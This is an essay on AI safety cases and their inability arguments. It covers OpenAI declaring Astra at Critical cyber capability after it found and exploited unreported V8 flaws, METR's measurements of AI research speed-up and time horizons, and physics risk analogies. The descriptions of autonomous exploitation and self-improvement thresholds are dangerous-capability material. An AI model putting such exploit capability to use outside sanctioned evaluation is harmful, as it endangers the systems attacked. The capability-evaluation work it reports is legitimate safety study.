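OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts its models' dangerous capabilities into levels. The company must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model at the High level before releasing it, and a model at the Critical level needs safeguards even during development. For hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

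OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability for Astra. OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level. It wasn't yet claiming that Astra had Critical capability, only that it no longer had good enough grounds to say that Astra lacked it. It therefore paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. This seems the right way to use an inability argument, because a company that waits for proof of danger gets no warning from its tests.

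The proof came within four weeks, when OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI made a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment led by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file.

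Successes like these are conclusive in a way that failures never are, but deciding that they reached the Critical level still took some judgement. OpenAI's examples come from browser software and one operating system, whereas the first of its two definitions of that level requires "many" critical systems.

Anthropic's decision about AI research was harder to check. The company has set a threshold at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and it plans much stricter security by the time it gets there. In August it said that it didn't believe its models had reached this point, and it invited METR to investigate. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks on the company's internal data and concluded that by October progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up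 to AI. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's estimate from test scores as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Since that interval includes values above and below two, it doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the company seemed to have crossed it already. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, so outsiders can't check it. Even if the company was right in August, it may have been wrong by October.

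### When a model outgrows the tests

An inability argument needs a test that the model fails, and by early 2026 METR was running out of such tests. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a person if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that this requires some tasks the model can do and some it can't. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an enlarged set of 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more.

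Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved some of the hardest tasks. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. The upper end matters most for safety, and 66 hours is more than a week and a half of full-time work, so the result doesn't support a claim that the model couldn't do a week's work unaided. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that the estimates were becoming more sensitive to the method of analysis. Correcting one mistake lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached the upper limit of what METR could measure, roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

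Filling the gap with forecasts is risky. In January, Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of 2026 would have a time horizon of about 24 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. A safety margin based on her January forecast would have been smaller than it looked.

METR reported new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and some that need judgement. In one of these, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. So testers can still find things that the best models do badly. But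 people have to mark this kind of work, and failing at it is weak evidence about most dangerous capabilities, since a model that is hopeless at designing tests could still be excellent at breaking into servers.

### Why such a case expires

Clymer and colleagues tie each safety case to a fixed period of use, after which regulators would have to assess the system again. That period may need to be short. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March, and 46% in November. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the models may not have improved by quite that much. Still, a safety case from March that relied on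 agents failing at such work would have needed checking again well before the end of the year.

A new model needs a new case, even if it comes from the same company and has a similar name. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). According to the safety report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Astra was the first model OpenAI had released that met the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

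For the same reason, no collection of inability arguments can show that human-level AI is impossible. Each argument relies on one system's scores and its response to fine-tuning, and a future machine may differ in both. Clymer and colleagues give GPT-2 as an example of a model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They are surely right, but this was no reason to expect that Astra would also be unlikely to cause one.

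Inability arguments also stop working as machines approach the human level. Clymer and colleagues think that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities they list. A machine that could do all human intellectual work could do what hackers and weapons scientists do, so an inability argument about those harms would fail. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that developers will rely on inability at first but not in the long run. For more capable systems, developers will have to show that safeguards would prevent harm, or that the system would behave well without them.

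## Working out how much doubt remains

Suppose somebody publishes a better proof than the ones so far, and experts can't find anything wrong with it. A careful reader might be 90% sure that the proof is sound. She would still have to decide whether the remaining 10% doubt is reason enough to keep thinking about human-level AI.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for such cases. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they really give its probability if their argument is sound. Since the argument may not be sound, the full probability is

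P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Here X is the event, A means that the argument is sound, and P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the probability. The true probability is then about a thousand times the reported one. If the report calls the catastrophe impossible, P(X|A) is zero, and any remaining probability comes from the chance of a flaw.

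### A proof trusted at 90%

Let X be the event that somebody builds human-level AI this century. If the proof is sound, which includes its bridging premise being true, X can't happen. Suppose the reader would give X a 50% chance if the proof turned out to be flawed. Then

P(X) = 0 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 5%.

She bases the 50% on everything else she knows, such as the existence of brains and the record of machines so far. It shouldn't be much higher than her estimate before she heard of the proof, because a failed proof that something is impossible is not evidence that it is possible. The table shows the effect of changing both of her figures.

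| Trust in the proof | 10% chance of X if it fails | 50% chance if it fails | 80% chance if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 25% | 40% |
| 90% | 1% | 5% | 8% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.08% |

To get below one in a million without changing her 50%, she would have to believe that fewer than one in 500,000 proofs that look this good are flawed.

Doubt about an argument can raise or lower a probability, but if the argument concludes that something is impossible, doubt can only raise it, because a probability can't be lower than zero. Ord and colleagues note that doubt lowers the probability of events that an argument makes almost certain. A person who is 90% confident in an argument that human-level AI is bound to arrive this century, and who would put the chance at 50% if the argument is wrong, should settle on 95%.

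### How often arguments fail

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. An astronomer who works out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth uses a theory of gravity. Her model consists of the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies she decides to include, and she then does the sums. If T, M and C mean that the theory, model and calculations are good enough for the purpose, then

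P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

Each part has failed in well-known cases. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. The theory of his day didn't include radioactivity, which produces heat underground. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another read them as metric.

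There are no good statistics on how often risk assessments are wrong, so Ord and colleagues use rough substitutes. Journals in medicine and biology had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but one analysis estimated that the figure would be between 100 and 1,000 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

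None of these figures measures how often impossibility proofs fail. Most of the statistical errors were slips in rounding or copying, which needn't affect a paper's conclusion, while many seriously flawed papers are never retracted. Still, the figures make it hard to defend an error rate far below one in a thousand, even for routine work. A proof about human-level AI isn't routine, and the best-known ones have had serious faults, so 10% seems a low estimate of the chance that the next one is flawed.

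In such a proof, the theory might include the conjecture that P does not equal NP, the model is the bridging premise, and the calculations are the steps of the proof. If a reader is 99% confident in the theory, 90% in the model and 99% in the calculations, her confidence in the whole is about 88%. If a computer checks every step, her confidence in the calculations rises to nearly 100%, but her confidence in the whole rises only to 89%, because a computer can't check whether the formal definitions fit real machines and real work.

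Ord and colleagues admit that their paper may contain a mistake. But even someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and safety reports should be taken at face value still has to raise the one-in-a-billion estimate about a hundredfold.

### What a second proof adds

A second proof can greatly reduce the remaining doubt. If a reader is 90% confident in each of two independent proofs, the chance that both are flawed is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Assuming a 50% chance of human-level AI if the proofs fail, adding the second proof lowers the remaining probability from 5% to 0.5%.

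Two proofs aren't independent if they share a doubtful premise. Suppose both assume that a machine can do people's work only by closely copying what they do, and that this assumption has an 8% chance of being false. Each proof also has about a 2% chance of some other flaw, so each is still about 90% likely to be sound. But the chance that both fail is slightly over 8%, and the remaining probability is 4%, which is hardly better than with one proof. The Ingenia theorem and Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems overlap in roughly this way, since neither covers a machine that gets the same results by other means.

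Some impossibility arguments contradict each other. Penrose holds that human thought goes beyond computation, while the Ingenia theorem assumes that it is computation. They can't both be sound, so anyone who gives one a 90% chance of being sound can give the other at most 10%. A long list of such arguments is therefore weaker evidence that human-level AI is impossible than its length suggests.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

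Physicists have more than once had to rule out the possibility that an experiment would destroy the world. During the design of the first atomic bomb, Edward Teller suggested that its heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and release enough energy to spread the reaction through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. In an interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe said he "didn't believe it from the first minute".

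The best-known calculation is the Los Alamos report LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from 1946, a year after the first test, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, which is written by a historian, though people often describe it as the work that cleared that test. The earlier reasoning was probably similar. By 1946 some of the physicists were thinking about hydrogen bombs, which would be far more powerful.

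Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the energy that fusion would add to a mass of hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. If the losses are always greater, the reaction dies out. When they were unsure of a figure, they used the most dangerous value. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they touch. The losses were still greater at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, was in the thousands at low temperatures but fell to about 1.6 at over 100 billion degrees. No bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature, and in a large enough volume of air, collisions between light and electrons would carry off still more energy.

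They nevertheless wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments "makes further work on the subject highly desirable", and they allowed for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. They had good reason to be cautious, because a safety factor of 1.6 protects against underestimating the gains by up to 60%, but not against leaving something out of the calculation.

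In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood did some of that further work by asking what would set off such a reaction. They found that even if the oceans had twenty times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons. This is more reassuring than a factor of 1.6, because their calculation would have to be wrong by an enormous amount for the danger to be real.

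### The Castle Bravo test

On 1 March 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. They had predicted an explosion of 6 to 7 megatons and got 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

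According to the usual account, which the Nuclear Secrecy Blog also gives, the bomb's designers assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in its fuel, lithium-6, would react. But fast neutrons from the explosion also broke lithium-7 atoms into helium and tritium, the best fusion fuel, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. Most of the lithium was lithium-7, so the bomb had much more fuel than its designers thought.

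The reaction seems to have been imaginable at the time. Bates and Chadwick (2024) report that a paper published on the day of the test estimated how readily lithium-7 produces tritium in one such reaction. The estimate was about a seventh of the modern value.

Ord and colleagues class the mistake as a failure of the model, since the designers understood nuclear physics well enough but left out an important reaction. The result was more than twice what they predicted, so a margin of 1.6 would not have covered it. The comparison with LA-602 is a little unfair, because LA-602 exaggerated the danger on purpose, whereas the Bravo prediction was a best estimate. But the Bravo team had excellent mathematicians, strong reasons to get it right and a well-tested theory, and one false assumption still made their prediction badly wrong. An impossibility proof about AI has to rely on assumptions about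 machines that nobody has built, with much less to test them against.

### Cosmic rays and the Large Hadron Collider

Physicists faced a similar question about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which smashes protons together at nearly the speed of light, before the European laboratory CERN switched it on in 2008. Some people feared that it would create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth, or "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into the same kind of matter.

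Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, answered for CERN that equivalent collisions had long occurred in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, hit the Earth constantly. About 250,000 of them a second have enough energy to match an LHC collision, which comes to more than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> since the Earth formed. The LHC was expected to produce about 10<sup>17</sup> collisions in each of its two main detectors. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of some hundred thousand LHC programmes, and the Sun, with a much larger surface, about a billion.

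This argument has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so anything it creates keeps moving fast and might fly straight through the Earth, but two protons colliding head-on in the LHC could create something slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues addressed this with several further arguments. Black holes small enough to be made in the LHC should evaporate at once. If they didn't, most would have an electric charge, and the Earth would have stopped the ones that cosmic rays made. If they were somehow both stable and neutral, white dwarfs and neutron stars would be dense enough to stop them, and astronomers can see that those stars have survived.

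Each of these arguments covers a way in which the previous one could fail, which is why Ord and colleagues praise a longer paper that set them out. They are more critical of the earlier safety work. A 1999 analysis for RHIC, an earlier American collider, used about 30 steps to put the risk from strangelets below 2 in a billion a year. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of being wrong, the chance of a mistake somewhere was 0.3%, over a million times the calculated limit on the risk. RHIC had already run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out an actual flaw. The analysis had ignored an observation selection effect, since people can only observe an Earth that has survived. They corrected for this and still found a very low risk.

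*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal study, takes up the same problem. It reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote CERN's review, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup> for a black-hole disaster. If the argument behind that number has even one chance in a billion of being wrong, the number makes no practical difference.

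Ord and colleagues calculate what CERN would have needed to show about the LHC's safety. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. A physicist could fairly reply that a flaw in the safety argument is no reason to expect planet-destroying black holes, which would require several unlikely things to be true at once.

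That reply doesn't work for human-level AI, because even if an impossibility proof fails, there are still positive reasons to think that human-level AI could exist. One is that natural processes have already produced human-level intelligence in human beings.

### What experts believe

If the proofs fail, expert opinion is one way to estimate the chance of human-level AI. In 2006, fifty years after the original Dartmouth conference, a poll at Dartmouth College's AI@50 conference asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 41% of respondents reportedly chose "never".

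The 41% is the share of people who chose "never", not the probability they gave it. A person might choose that answer with 55% confidence or with 99%. Suppose the 41% were 95% sure, and everyone else gave "never" a 10% chance. The average chance of "never" would be about 45%, so the group would still, on average, have thought such machines more likely than not to come eventually. "Every aspect of human intelligence" may also include feelings or consciousness, which a machine might not need to do human work.

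The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, answering a question about work, gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would recognise AGI before 2100. The other 20% covers AGI never arriving, arriving after 2100, or existing without the panel being able to agree about it, so this expert's probability for "never" is presumably well below 20%.

The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the contrast doesn't measure how far opinion has moved. Experts also have a poor record of predicting AI, and most of them have probably never studied the impossibility proofs. Still, a reader with no better estimate could use 80% as the chance of human-level AI if the proof fails. If the reader is 90% confident in the proof, the overall chance of human-level AI is 10% of 80%, or 8%.

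### When the remaining doubt is small enough to ignore

Whether 5% or 8% is small enough depends on how bad the outcome could be and what it would cost to guard against it. Suppose human-level AI, if it arrives, has a 1% chance of killing a billion people, and some precaution would cut this danger by a tenth. If human-level AI were certain to arrive, the precaution would save a million lives on average. If the chance of its arrival were 5%, the precaution would save 50,000.

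Suppose hospitals could save 1,000 lives with the money the precaution requires. The precaution is worth taking if human-level AI has more than a 0.1% chance of arriving. A reader who would put that chance at 50% if the proof failed could reject the precaution only if she were more than 99.8% confident in the proof. A precaution that caused 100,000 deaths, perhaps by delaying new medicines, would be worth taking only if the chance were above 10%, so she should reject it at 5%. The same doubt can therefore justify safety research and inspections without justifying a halt to all development. Her answer also depends on the 1%, which people dispute at least as much as the chance of human-level AI.

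*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends precaution on the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in 1986 after dismissing the warnings of engineers such as Roger Boisjoly. Critics may say that engineers have objective probabilities, while estimates about AI are guesses. The paper answers that there were no large statistical trials for Challenger either, and that people who have to choose must use whatever rough estimates they can get, since doing nothing is also a choice.

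The usual objection is that this reasoning can justify anything. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands £10 and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying, but if there is one chance in a billion that he isn't, paying him saves 1,000 lives on average. If that doesn't persuade his victim, he can threaten more people.

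Ord and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. This reply works for pencils, and for most muggers, since paying one might have terrible consequences too. It works less well for AI. Slowing AI down could save lives or cause deaths, but the arguments for each are different, so people have to weigh them.

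A better answer is that 5% isn't tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* makes the same point about the probabilities of disaster that people in AI have claimed. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than 5%. The objection would be strong against someone who was 99.9999% sure of an impossibility proof and still demanded expensive precautions because the harm might be infinite. But being that sure would take several sound-looking proofs that share no doubtful premise.
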